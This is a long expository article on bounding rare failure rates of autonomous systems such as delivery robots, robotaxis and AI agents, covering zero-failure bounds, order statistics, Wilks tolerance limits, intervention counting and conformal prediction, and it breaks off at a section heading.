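# Bounding the rate of rare failures in autonomous systems with order statistics

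## What an upper bound on a failure rate says

Autonomous systems, such as delivery robots or AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer, usually work under human supervision before they work alone. A good system finishes this period with a few close calls and perhaps no accidents. To describe how high its failure rate could still be, analysts usually compute an upper confidence bound from the record. This is a ceiling on the failure probability, set by a rule that puts it too low in only a small, known share of cases. One way to derive it uses order statistics, the values of a sample arranged by size, and requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution the values come from.

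In a system safe enough to consider deploying, nearly all the data come from uneventful operation and carry little information about failures. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem the curse of rarity. It cites a target of one failure in a billion flight hours for aircraft, and one in ten thousand items for robots that handle objects. Nobody can measure the aircraft rate by waiting for failures, and measuring even the robot rate that way is slow.

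### Trials, failures and severity scores

A trial is one unit of operation, such as a single delivery trip, that either contains a failure or does not. A failure is the harmful event whose probability per trial, p, the analyst wants to bound, such as a collision involving a delivery robot. The record contains n trials and k failures. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) uses "failure" more loosely to cover a crash, a fatality, a near miss or a human takeover, depending on what the assessor cares about. That also works if the assessor picks one event and keeps to it, because a bound on the rate of takeovers is not a bound on the rate of crashes.

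A near miss is an event that came close to a failure by a stated measure but did not become one. If the operators set the threshold at 10 centimeters, a robot that stops 5 centimeters from a pedestrian's foot has had a near miss. An intervention is an action by which a human supervisor takes over, stops or corrects the system, such as pressing the stop button as the robot rolls toward a curb. Some events involve both, but a nervous supervisor may stop a robot that was not close to a failure, and a robot may pass within 10 centimeters of a stroller before anyone reacts.

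A severity score is a number for each trial that rises as the trial comes closer to failure, with failure at a fixed threshold. Suppose the score is 100 minus the smallest gap, in centimeters, between the robot and any person during the trip, so that contact scores 100. Five trips with smallest gaps of 69, 88, 29, 95 and 46 centimeters then score 31, 12, 71, 5 and 54. Sorted, the scores are:

5, 12, 31, 54, 71

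Each value in the sorted list is an order statistic, the value at a given rank. The largest is 71 and the third largest is 31. Textbooks usually count ranks from the bottom, but in safety work the largest values matter most. In a record without failures, the largest score stayed below the threshold, so a method built on sorted values can also handle a count of zero failures.

### An example record

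The calculations throughout use one invented record. A delivery robot made 10,000 supervised trips without a collision, 100 on each of 100 site-days, where a site-day is one site on one day. Its operators logged 20 near misses. The supervisor intervened in 12 of them, and reviewers judged that 3 of those interventions had prevented a collision.

So n is 10,000 and, if a failure means a collision under supervision, k is 0. This result describes the robot and its supervisors together. The supervisors prevented 3 collisions, so the robot alone would probably have done worse, and an analyst who wants the rate for unsupervised operation cannot simply count those trips as successes.

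Turning such a record into a bound requires the supervised trials to be independent and representative. Trials are independent if the outcome of one does not change the probabilities for another. They are representative if they come from the same distribution of situations and behavior as the deployment of interest. Neither condition is guaranteed for the delivery robot, because its 100 trips on a site-day share the same weather and sidewalks.

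### Why no failures does not mean no risk

Suppose the robot's true collision probability is 1 in 10,000 per trip. If trips are independent, it has about a 37% chance of completing 10,000 of them without a collision. That chance is about 90% if the collision probability is 1 in 100,000, 5% if it is 3 in 10,000, and less than 1 in 20,000 if it is 1 in 1,000. A clean record is therefore strong evidence against the high rates but very weak evidence against the low ones, and it cannot show that the rate is zero.

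The 95% zero-failure upper bound is the failure rate at which the chance of a clean record is 5%, or about 3/n. For the example record, that is 0.0003, or 3 collisions in 10,000 trips. (The 3 in 3/n is unrelated to the 3 prevented collisions.) A rate at the bound would mean about 300 collisions in a million trips. The true rate may be far lower, so it would be a mistake to quote the bound as the robot's estimated collision rate.

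Doctors faced the same problem earlier. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, wrote for surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths, or even no complications. They recommended 3/n as the maximum risk consistent with n uneventful operations, for n above 30. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the same rule and raises the question of how thorough the methods for detecting the events were, which should be answered before any calculation. If the robot clips a garden gate but no camera records it and no supervisor sees it, the trip is logged as clean, and the formula cannot correct for the missed event.

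A low bound on how often failures occur also doesn't show how severe they are. *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error* (2026) studies simulated computing devices, each with slightly different random imperfections. None of 1,000 devices exceeded the error threshold, which gave an upper limit of 0.37% on the probability of exceeding it. This is slightly above 3/n because the calculation used a stricter confidence level, equivalent to 97.5% for a one-sided bound. The paper states that such limits carry no information about how severe the errors of rarer devices are. Likewise, a bound of 0.0003 on the delivery robot's collisions doesn't show whether a collision would bruise someone's shin or break their hip.

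### What the 95% refers to

An upper confidence bound is a number computed from the data by a rule chosen so that the bound falls below the true failure probability p in at most a share δ of repeated samples. The confidence level is 1 − δ, so the customary δ = 0.05 gives 95%. If the same robot, with p unchanged, repeated the whole 10,000-trip program many times and an analyst computed a new bound each time, some of the bounds would be too low by luck. The rule guarantees that this happens in at most 5% of the programs. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) says such bounds "are allowed to be wrong" a proportion δ of the time.

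After about 3,000 trips without a failure, the upper bound is 0.001, and an engineer can correctly report 95% confidence that p is below 0.001. This is different from a 95% probability that p is below 0.001, which is how most people will understand it. The probability claim can be badly wrong even when the confidence claim is correct.

Suppose a regulator approves any robot design with 3,000 clean trips, and manufacturers submit 1,000 designs. Of these, 990 have a p of 0.0011, just over the limit of 0.001, and 10 have a p of 0.0001. Each poor design has a 3.7% chance of a clean record, so about 36 of them pass. Each good design has a 74% chance, so about 7 pass. About five in six approved designs are therefore over the limit, even though each has a 95% upper bound below it.

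The rule still met its guarantee. It approved fewer than 5% of the designs that were over the limit, and when a poor design recorded a collision, its bound was higher and correct. If the mix is reversed, with 990 good designs and 10 poor ones, about 733 good designs pass and, on average, less than one poor one. An approved design then has a better than 99.9% chance of being under the limit, against about 17% before. The test and the clean record are the same in both cases, but the robot came from a different mix of designs, and the confidence level contains no information about that mix.

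Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, make the same point with a deliberately silly procedure for locating the mean of a population. The procedure draws two numbers. If the first is larger, it reports the entire number line as the interval; otherwise it reports an empty interval. Before the draw, there is a 50% chance that the reported interval will contain the mean, so this is a valid 50% confidence procedure. After the draw, nobody would give the reported interval a 50% chance of containing the mean, because the whole line always contains it and the empty interval never does.

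Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s, asked whether the stated probability applies to a particular interval once the sample has been drawn. Morey and colleagues quote his reply, "The answer is obviously in the negative." The statistician Arthur Bowley objected at the time that people want exactly the probability Neyman declined to give, and wondered whether the confidence was a "confidence trick". Neyman replied, in effect, that his method controls how often a user goes wrong over many uses and was never meant to measure belief about a single case.

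The misreading is very common, and training does not seem to correct it. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a 95% confidence interval, including that the true mean has a 95% probability of lying inside it. Only about 2% rejected all six, and the more experienced participants did no better. Other researchers have criticized the questionnaire's wording, so the 2% may be too low, but studies with different questions also found high error rates.

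Anyone who wants a probability for this particular robot needs a prior distribution, which the regulator lacked. The prior states how plausible the various values of p were before the trips began. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that the result is a Bayesian credible interval, which rests on all the assumptions of a confidence interval plus the prior. With no failures in the data, the choice of prior matters a good deal. For the example record, a flat prior puts the 95% limit at about 3.0 collisions in 10,000 trips, and the Jeffreys prior, another standard neutral choice, puts it at about 1.9. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that even priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting conclusions, and recommends being candid and building what one actually knows into the prior.

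That advice is reasonable for a company making its own decision, but it is harder to follow when a manufacturer and a regulator would choose different priors. Zhao and colleagues also note that various standards require frequentist confidence. Frequentist confidence is useful here because its guarantee holds for any value of p, so the two sides don't need to agree beforehand on how good the robot probably is.

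### From factory quality control to robots

The use of sorted observations for such guarantees goes back to Samuel Wilks, a statistician at Princeton. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Wilks, Samuel Stanley* (2008), he took up the problem to meet a need expressed by Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who originated statistical quality control in manufacturing. A manufacturer wants limits within which, say, 99% of the parts will fall, but measurements of real parts often do not follow the bell curve. In 1941 Wilks showed that two suitably chosen order statistics from a large enough sample provide such limits, called tolerance limits, at a stated confidence for any continuous distribution. The next year he worked out what an order statistic from one sample implies about a second sample from the same source, which is close to what a robot operator wants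 to know about next month's trips.

Nuclear engineers adopted the idea for computer simulations of reactor accidents. Each run of a simulation uses randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs and produces, for instance, a peak temperature of the metal cladding around the fuel. With 59 runs, the highest temperature serves as a "95/95" limit, meaning that with 95% confidence, at least 95% of all possible runs would stay below it. Glaeser (2010), in *Uncertainty Analysis Becoming Common Practice in Safety Assessment*, reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed an order-statistics method from the reactor company AREVA in 2003 and another from Westinghouse in 2004. He also explains that if the 95/95 limit lies below the regulatory limit, then with 95% confidence the probability of complying is at least 95%, which puts an upper bound of 5% on the probability of a violation.

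*Wilks' formula applied to computational tools* attributes the method's popularity in the industry to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation. But the method's bounds are cautious, sometimes very cautious. In *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, Hallee and Metzroth (2017) applied the 59-run rule to a case where the true 95th percentile was 1.645 and got 2.313, about 41% too high. Part of the excess arises because ranks are whole numbers, so the analyst often has to use a rank that gives more confidence than the target (*Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals*, 2026).

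Roboticists adopted these tools late. Vincent and colleagues trace one of the bounds they use to 1945 and remark that many practitioners seem not to know it. They run a robot's control program many times, in a simulator or on the physical machine, and score each run. The bounds depend on the number of runs and the chosen error rate, not on how complicated the robot is.

For language models, the gap between the number of queries in testing and in use is even wider, since evaluations contain hundreds or thousands of queries and deployed models handle billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) scores each query by the probability that it elicits a harmful response, and uses the largest scores in a small test to forecast the worst queries in a much larger deployment. Unlike Wilks's method, this predicts scores higher than any in the sample,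 so it requires an assumption about the shape of the tail of the score distribution.

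## Turning supervised operation into usable data

The delivery robot's raw log records positions, stops and supervisors' notes. Someone turned it into 10,000 trials with no failures by counting each trip as a trial and each collision as a failure. Other definitions would produce different bounds from the same log, so the analyst has to choose and defend the definitions before calculating anything.

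### Choosing the trial

A trial could be a mile, an hour, a trip or a task. Zhao and colleagues distinguish separate units such as trips, which each have a probability of failure, from continuous exposure, which has a rate of failures per mile or hour. For rare failures, the two approaches give almost the same numbers. If the robot's average trip covers half a mile and takes 15 minutes, a bound of 3 collisions in 10,000 trips is also 3 in 5,000 miles, or 3 in 2,500 hours.

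These figures stop being interchangeable when the robot's work changes. Suppose the company moves the robot to a suburb where the average trip is two miles. If the danger grows with distance, the old per-trip bound is too low for the new trips, and the per-mile bound is the better guide. If most of the danger comes at the doorstep, when the robot meets the customer, the per-trip bound is better. "The denominator defines the question", write Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, a paper on the misuse of operating data from self-driving cars.

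Cutting the trips into smaller pieces doesn't tighten the bound. With one second as the trial, the record has 9 million trials and the bound is about 1 collision in 3 million seconds, but a trip lasts 900 seconds, so the bound per trip is still 3 in 10,000. It is also much harder to believe that the trials are independent, because a camera fogged in one second is fogged in the next. Similarly, if an AI agent working on a computer misreads its instructions at step 3, it may carry the mistake through the next 50 steps, so the whole task is a better trial than the single step.

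Larger trials have the opposite problem. If each site-day is one trial, the weather and sidewalks that its trips share no longer violate independence, because they fall inside the same trial. But there are only 100 trials, so the bound on the share of site-days with a collision is about 3%. A site-day with a dozen collisions also counts the same as a site-day with one. Zhao and colleagues accept any unit for which the analyst can justify the assumptions, but they warn that software updates and changing surroundings can alter the failure probability partway through a program, whatever the unit.

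### Outcomes that interventions hide

The analyst also has to decide which failure rate to bound. The failure-free record gives a bound for the robot and its supervisors together, which is enough if the supervisors will stay. A company that plans to withdraw them needs a bound for the robot alone.

On 9,988 of the trips, nobody intervened and nothing happened, so the record also shows what an unsupervised robot would have done. (This assumes that pedestrians treat a lone robot the same way as one with a person walking behind it.) On the other 12 trips the supervisor acted, and nobody saw what the robot would have done next. An unsupervised robot would therefore have had a collision on between 0 and 12 of the trips. The next section computes the bounds for 12 and for 3 events, but an analyst first needs a reason to choose between these counts.

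### Counting interventions

The simplest rule counts all 12 interventions as failures. It requires no judgment and includes every collision that an intervention prevented, but it also counts every false alarm. The rate also depends partly on the supervisors' temperament, so it falls when a calm supervisor replaces a nervous one, even though the robot has not changed. A company judged by this count has a reason to discourage its supervisors from intervening, which makes testing more dangerous.

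Counting only the interventions that reviewers judged necessary brings the number down to 3. The resulting bound may be too low, because a reviewer may dismiss an intervention that did prevent a collision. The reviewer often works for the company, and the evidence can be limited. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes an earlier analysis of takeover reports that companies filed in California from 2017 to 2021. Many of the reports were repetitive and lacked the information needed to reconstruct what had happened.

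Instrument data doesn't always show whether an intervention was necessary either. A common measure of danger is time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that this calculation assumes constant speeds, which isn't true when a driver is braking. A falling time to collision therefore doesn't establish that a crash was unavoidable. A careful team would write down its criteria for a necessary intervention in advance, have two people judge each case separately, and count the cases they disagree on as failures.

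A team with good recordings can instead replay each scene in simulation without the human. The robotaxi company Waymo published a detailed example in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), which covers more than 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all driven in 2019 with a trained operator behind the wheel. Waymo examined every disengagement, meaning every time the car left automated mode.

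For each one, the team gave the driving software the recorded sensor data and the car's position and speed just before the operator took over, then simulated the car's path over the next few seconds. They checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded positions of other road users. Those people had reacted to the operator's driving, so the team did not immediately count an overlap as a collision. Suppose the operator drives past a pedestrian for whom the software would have slowed down. The driver behind has no reason to brake, so in the replay that driver's recorded path runs through the slower simulated Waymo. In such cases the team replaced the other driver's recorded path with one from a model of how people brake and swerve, and checked again for contact.

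Fewer than 0.1% of disengagements, 27 in all, led to simulated contact. The cars also had 20 real contacts, for a total of 47. For two of the real contacts, the simulated replay without the operator was moderately worse than the actual event, so the paper counts them as simulated and reports 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. None of the 47 would be expected to cause severe injuries.

An analyst who counted only real contacts would have found fewer than half of the contacts predicted if the cars had driven without human intervention. Counting every disengagement as a failure would have overcounted failures by a much larger margin. If 27 contacts came from less than 0.1% of disengagements, there were more than 27,000 disengagements.

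The number of contacts counted from replays depends on the models used to simulate them. In one event, a driver cut in front of the Waymo and braked hard for no visible reason, and the simulated Waymo touched the other car at 1 mph. If the simulated Waymo had braked slightly earlier, the contact would not have happened. In another event, a car came the wrong way down the Waymo's lane late at night. The team assumed the other driver was impaired or exhausted and would not swerve, so the replay ended with the car hitting a stopped Waymo at 29 mph.

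The models also produce a single response to each situation, whereas real drivers' reaction times vary enough to determine whether a collision happens. Schwall and colleagues call their replays "informative, but not definitive". *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes closed-course tests that check parts of the simulation against reality, for example whether the real car brakes as hard as the simulated one. These tests cannot confirm how another driver would have reacted.

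Schwall and colleagues replayed each scene with the software version that had been driving at the time. A newer version would probably have done better, partly because engineers had used those same disengagements to improve it, so its results would have been misleading. If the delivery company replays its 12 interventions, it should use the version that was running on those trips.

A team could also run each replay many times with varied reactions to estimate each intervention's probability of ending in a collision. The record would then contain fractional failures, which require the Bayesian treatment described in the section on deployment decisions.

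### Failures that never reach the record

Other failures happen in full but go unrecorded, like the clipped garden gate in the introduction. An AI agent may delete the wrong file without anyone noticing for months.

Let d be the share of failures that supervisors or instruments catch and record. If p is the true failure rate, the rate of recorded failures is p × d, so p equals the recorded rate divided by d. Nobody knows d exactly, and overestimating it would make the bound on p too low. The analyst should therefore divide an upper bound on the recorded rate by a lower bound on d.

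Epidemiologists do the same when a test misses some infections. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, a paper on a tapeworm disease, gives a general formula. If a share p of people are infected, and the test detects a share b of them and wrongly flags a share a of healthy people, the expected share of positive results is a + (b − a)p. With no false alarms, a is zero, so p is that expected share divided by b.

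A large COVID-19 survey in England used this kind of correction to plan its sample size. According to its protocol, *REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus*, 476 negative tests in a local area would rule out a prevalence above 1.2% if the test detected 65% of infections. The limit would have been about 0.8% if it detected all of them. The planners chose 65% because the test detected about 70% of infections in clinics, and they expected it to detect slightly fewer when people swabbed themselves.

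For the delivery robot, suppose the company stages 50 minor collisions and its supervisors record 45 of them. The estimate of d is 0.9, and its lower bound at 97.5% confidence is 0.78. With no recorded collisions in 10,000 trips, the upper bound on the recorded rate, also at 97.5%, is 3.7 in 10,000. Dividing 3.7 by 0.78 gives an upper bound of about 4.7 collisions in 10,000 trips, compared with 3.0 before the correction. Each bound used in the division is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so the result still has at least 95% confidence.

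Reviewers often check only some of a system's actions. Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions and a reviewer examines a random sample of 500 without finding a failure. Then n is 500, and the bound is about 0.6%, or 60 harmful actions in the full 10,000. The other 9,500 actions don't count toward n, because a failure among them would have gone unseen. If the reviewer also misses some failures within the sample, the analyst has to divide the bound by a lower bound on d. The sample must also be random. If the reviewer looked at 500 actions because a monitoring program had flagged them, the result doesn't apply to the unflagged actions.

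### Supervisors and rare failures

The share d can also change as the system improves. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that supervisors find it harder to keep a test safe as the automation matures. Koopman uses the example of stop signs in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* to explain why. If a car stops at only half of them, the driver will be ready to brake at every one. After 999 correct stops in a row, hardly anyone will be ready when the car drives through the thousandth. He adds that people who have tuned out can need tens of seconds to work out what is happening around them, and a crash can take far less time.

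Laboratory research on visual search supports the argument. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people searching displays for a target missed 7% of targets when 50% of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Experience doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and others in which drivers were less likely to notice road hazards when hazards were rare.

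Targets are often rarer in practice than in that experiment. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts them well below 1% in cancer screening and baggage checks, and the delivery robot's supervisors intervened on about 0.1% of trips. Watching a moving robot is a different task from searching a display, so the supervisors may not miss 30% of failures, but it would be unwise to assume that they catch nearly all of them.

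This casts doubt on the 45 out of 50 in the example. If the company staged all 50 collisions in one week, it measured supervisors who had learned to expect trouble. To measure d under ordinary conditions, the company would have to spread the staged collisions over months and announce none of them. Researchers have also tried inserting known targets to keep people alert. A company that does this also measures d, but only for supervision that includes the inserted targets, and d may drop once it stops inserting them.

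A falling number of interventions is ambiguous for the same reason. The robot may have improved, or its supervisors may have stopped paying attention.

### Disengagement reports in California

The number of interventions a company reports depends on which events it has to count. From 2014, California required companies testing autonomous vehicles to report their disengagements. The definition, quoted in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), covered cases where the technology failed or where safety required the test driver to take over immediately. Schwall and colleagues, as described above, used "disengagement" for any exit from automated mode.

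Their figures imply at least one disengagement every 230 miles or so. Under the state's definition, Waymo reported 174 disengagements in about 3.3 million test miles in the 2025 reporting year, or one every 19,234 miles, according to a tally in Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*. Six years of development account for some of the difference, but the state's narrower definition probably accounts for much of it.

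The same tally gives one disengagement every 60,682 miles for Zoox and one every 646 miles for Nuro, two other robotaxi developers. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, treats Nuro's figure as evidence that its cars are not ready. It may be right, but Nuro's higher rate could also come from harder streets or test drivers who take over sooner, and a count of disengagements cannot separate these explanations. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) warns against such comparisons between companies in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), and notes that the reports leave out cars operating under deployment permits. Lin and colleagues add that companies choose their own vehicles, routes and testing strategies.

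In April 2026 California dropped disengagement reports. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. It describes the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode", which is broader than the definition the Assembly quotes. Since official accounts of the rule differ this much, companies are unlikely to have all applied it in the same way.

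Companies must now report takeovers in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires them to do so "irrespective of the results of simulations", so a company cannot leave out a takeover because a simulated replay ended harmlessly. Under the new definition, if a car is working as designed but misjudges a cyclist and the test driver brakes, whether that counts as a malfunction depends on how the company interprets the word.

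A bound computed from the old reports would therefore refer to different events than one computed from the new reports. The delivery company can protect itself against such changes by logging every takeover with its reason and sensor data, and applying a definition afterward.

### Fixing a severity score in advance

Counting only failures treats a trip that missed a toddler by 2 centimeters the same as one that encountered nobody. A severity score preserves that difference, but it has to be chosen. The score should have a fixed threshold for failure, and instruments should be able to compute it for every trial, including those that no supervisor thought worth noting.

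Time to collision fits this description fairly well. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) classifies simulated encounters by their minimum generalized time to collision. Zero is a crash, anything up to 0.5 seconds is a near-crash, up to 1 second is a high-risk encounter, and up to 2 seconds is a minor conflict. Smaller values mean more danger, so an analyst who wants a score that rises with danger would reverse the sign.

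California's new rules contain another measure with a fixed threshold, hard braking. Companies must report each time a test vehicle in autonomous mode brakes harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 meters per second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Anyone can check such a definition against the data. But hard braking measures how the car reacted, not how close it came to hitting something. A car that drives into a pedestrian without braking would not register, so hard braking would be a poor severity score for collisions.

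Interventions hide how severe an event would have been, just as they hide its outcome. The introduction's score is 100 minus the smallest gap in centimeters, so if a supervisor stops a robot 40 centimeters from a pedestrian, the robot scores 60. Without the supervisor it might have scored 100. Interventions therefore lower some of the largest scores, the ones that a bound based on sorted values depends on. The analyst can instead use the gap from a replay, or assume the worst and enter 100, but has to choose a rule before seeing which one gives the better result.

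An analyst who tries ten scores and reports only the one with the lowest bound no longer has 95% confidence in that bound. If the ten bounds were independent, the chance that at least one of them was too low could be as high as 40%. Scores computed from the same trips are related, so the real chance would be lower by an unknown amount.

But it is hard to choose a good score without seeing any data. One solution is to use some of the data only for this choice. The delivery company could use its first 1,000 trips to compare scores, commit to one in writing, and compute the bound from the remaining 9,000. If there are no collisions, this raises the bound from 3.0 to 3.3 in 10,000 trips.

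## Deriving the bound from sorted observations

Once the delivery company has committed to a severity score and sorted its trips, it knows which recorded trip was the worst, but not what share of the robot's future trips would be worse. Probability theory gives an upper bound on that share at a chosen confidence, and the bound is the same for every continuous distribution of scores. A bound on the failure probability follows in one more step. The derivation assumes that the trials are independent and representative, two conditions discussed in later sections.

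### From scores to shares

The five trips in the introduction scored 5, 12, 31, 54 and 71. Suppose we knew the score of every trip the robot could make, and replaced each of the five scores with the percentage of all trips that score higher. The 71 might become 8%, and the 5 might become 97%.

A random trip has a 1% chance of being among the worst 1% of all trips, a 20% chance of being among the worst 20%, and likewise for any other percentage. The share of trips that score higher than a random trip is therefore uniformly distributed, meaning it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In symbols, if F(x) is the probability that a trip scores x or less, then F(X) is uniform for a random score X, and so is the share above it, 1 − F(X). This holds whether the scores cluster around 10 or spread evenly up to 90, or have any other distribution, as long as F is continuous so that no two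 trips tie.

Let r be a rank counted from the top, with r = 1 for the largest score. The share of all trips above the r-th largest recorded score exceeds ε exactly when fewer than r of the recorded trips came from the worst ε of all trips. For example, with r = 2 and ε = 10%, if two or more recorded trips came from the worst 10%, the second-largest score is in that group, and less than 10% of all trips score above it. If fewer than two did, the second-largest score is outside that group, and more than 10% of all trips score above it.

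Each of the n trips has probability ε of coming from the worst ε, so the number that do follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. This gives

P(share above the r-th largest > ε) = Σ C(n, j) ε^j (1 − ε)^(n − j), for j from 0 to r − 1,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j trips out of n. A share with these probabilities follows a beta distribution, written Beta(r, n − r + 1), and its average is r/(n + 1). Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proves the link between the binomial and beta distributions with the same counting argument. For the five trips, the share above the 71 follows Beta(1, 5), with an average of 1/6, and the share above the 31 follows Beta(3, 3), with an average of 1/2.

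To turn this into a limit, the analyst sets the probability equal to δ and solves for ε. This was laborious before computers, and *Non-Parametric Tolerance Limits* (Murphy, 1948) contains graphs of the solutions for samples of up to 500.

### The zero-failure bound

For the largest score, the sum has a single term, (1 − ε)^n, which is the chance that all n trips avoided the worst ε. Setting it equal to δ gives

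ε = 1 − δ^(1/n).

With five trips, the 95% limit is 45%, so nearly half of all trips could score above 71. With 10,000 trips, the limit is 3.0 in 10,000.

A trip is a failure if it scores 100 or more. If no recorded trip failed, the largest recorded score is below 100, so every possible failure lies above it. The failure probability p therefore cannot exceed the share of trips that score above the largest recorded score, and an upper bound on that share is also an upper bound on p. This zero-failure bound is 1 − δ^(1/n), which is close to −ln(δ)/n when n is large. For δ = 0.05, −ln(δ) is 2.996, which gives the familiar approximation 3/n.

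The 3/n approximation is poor for very small samples. *REIN* (2026), a paper on language models that learn when to abstain, labels a problem as beyond a model if none of several sampled answers is correct. The same formula applies here, although the event is a success rather than a failure. If all 8, 16, 32 or 64 answers are wrong, the 95% upper bound on the model's chance of success is 31.23%, 17.07%, 8.94% or 4.57%, respectively. The 3/n rule gives 37.5% for 8 answers, which is about 6 percentage points too high, and 4.7% for 64, which is nearly right.

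Solving the formula for n shows that a target bound of ε requires at least ln(δ)/ln(1 − ε) clean trials. The table lists the number of trials needed at 95% confidence, along with the number needed if the analyst uses the second-largest score.

| Limit on the share above the score | Trials needed, largest score | Trials needed, second-largest score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 93 |
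| 0.01 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The exact solution for 0.05 is 58.4, which must be rounded up to 59. Pál and Makai (2002), in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, print 58 and explain in a footnote that engineers use 59. Their table also has 28 and 298 where rounding up gives 29 and 299. The difference hardly matters in practice, but 58 trials give 94.9% confidence, which does not meet a 95% requirement.

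### Choosing a lower rank

The second-largest score falls outside the worst ε fraction when at most one trial came from that fraction, which has probability (1 − ε)^n + nε(1 − ε)^(n − 1). With 59 trials and ε = 0.05, this is about 20%, so an analyst who drops the largest score and uses the next one has only about 80% confidence. It takes 93 trials to bring the probability down to 5%. For the same 5%, the third-largest score needs 124 trials and the seventh-largest needs 234.

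A limit set by a lower-ranked value in a larger sample usually varies less than one set by the largest value in a smaller sample. Pál and Makai drew 1,000 samples of 58 values from a skewed distribution whose true 95th percentile was 27.7. The largest value exceeded that percentile in 949 of the samples, as a confidence of 94.9% predicts, but it ranged from 22.6 to 132.3, which is nearly five times the true percentile. Pál and Makai note that the second largest of 93 values can still be higher than the largest of 58.

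The method limits the share of values that exceed the largest one seen so far. This limit can be misread as a maximum, but some later values will exceed it. In the same simulation, an earlier sample of 58 had a largest value of 45.0, a valid limit because it lay above the 95th percentile. Even so, 224 of the 1,000 later samples contained a value above 45.0.

Chen and Zhou (2008), in *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control*, recommend a lower rank when a few values lie far above the rest. They study controllers for systems with uncertain components, where a controller designed around the most extreme sample may perform poorly the rest of the time. But their theorem applies only to a rank fixed in advance, so an analyst who looks at the sorted values and picks the rank just below a convenient gap loses the guarantee.

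### The average and the 95% bound

The next trip is as likely as any of the n recorded trips to be the worst of the n + 1, so its chance of scoring above all of them is 1/(n + 1). The share of trips that score above the largest recorded score is therefore also 1/(n + 1) on average. After 10,000 trips, that is about 1 in 10,000, a third of the 95% bound.

The share above the largest score exceeds this average about 37% of the time, so reporting the average as an upper bound would give only about 63% confidence.

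Conformal prediction, a popular method in machine learning, puts a margin around a model's predictions, so that a predicted delivery time of 20 minutes might become 14 to 26 minutes. It sets the width of the margin using the model's sorted errors on a set of earlier cases, called the calibration set. The standard guarantee is that the next case will fall within the margin with a stated probability, averaged over all the calibration sets the analyst might have drawn. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that this guarantee still allows an unusual calibration set to produce margins that miss nearly all future cases.

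Conformal prediction can reach a target miss rate of 5% with 19 calibration cases, because on average 1/20 of new errors exceed the largest of the 19 calibration errors. However, the 19 cases have a 38% chance of producing a margin with a miss rate above 5%. Wilks's tolerance limits, described in the introduction, need 59 cases and reduce that chance to just under 5%.

Vovk showed that the usual form of conformal prediction also satisfies a guarantee like Wilks's, which specifies both the share of cases covered and a confidence level. With 999 calibration cases and an average miss rate of 5%, the 95% upper bound on the actual miss rate is about 6.2%, and the gap narrows as cases accumulate. When the threshold is the largest score, the 95% bound is about three times the average whether there are 100 calibration cases or a million, so anyone bounding rare failures has to know whether a figure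 is the average or the 95% bound.

According to *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022), any method that keeps the miss rate below ε with confidence 1 − δ also has an average miss rate of at most ε + δ − εδ. For a 95/95 limit, this bound is 9.75%, which allows for a method that misses everything in the 5% of samples where its miss rate exceeds 5%. Using the largest of 59 scores as the limit gives a much lower average miss rate of 1/60, or 1.7%.

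The average requires only that the trials be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the results is equally likely, while the 95% bound requires them to be independent. If all 100 trips on one site-day were nearly identical, the next trip that day would still have a 1 in 101 chance of setting a record, by symmetry. But the 100 trips would contain little more information about other days than a single trip, so a bound of 3 in 100 for the robot's work in general would be far too optimistic.

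### Averages over different situations

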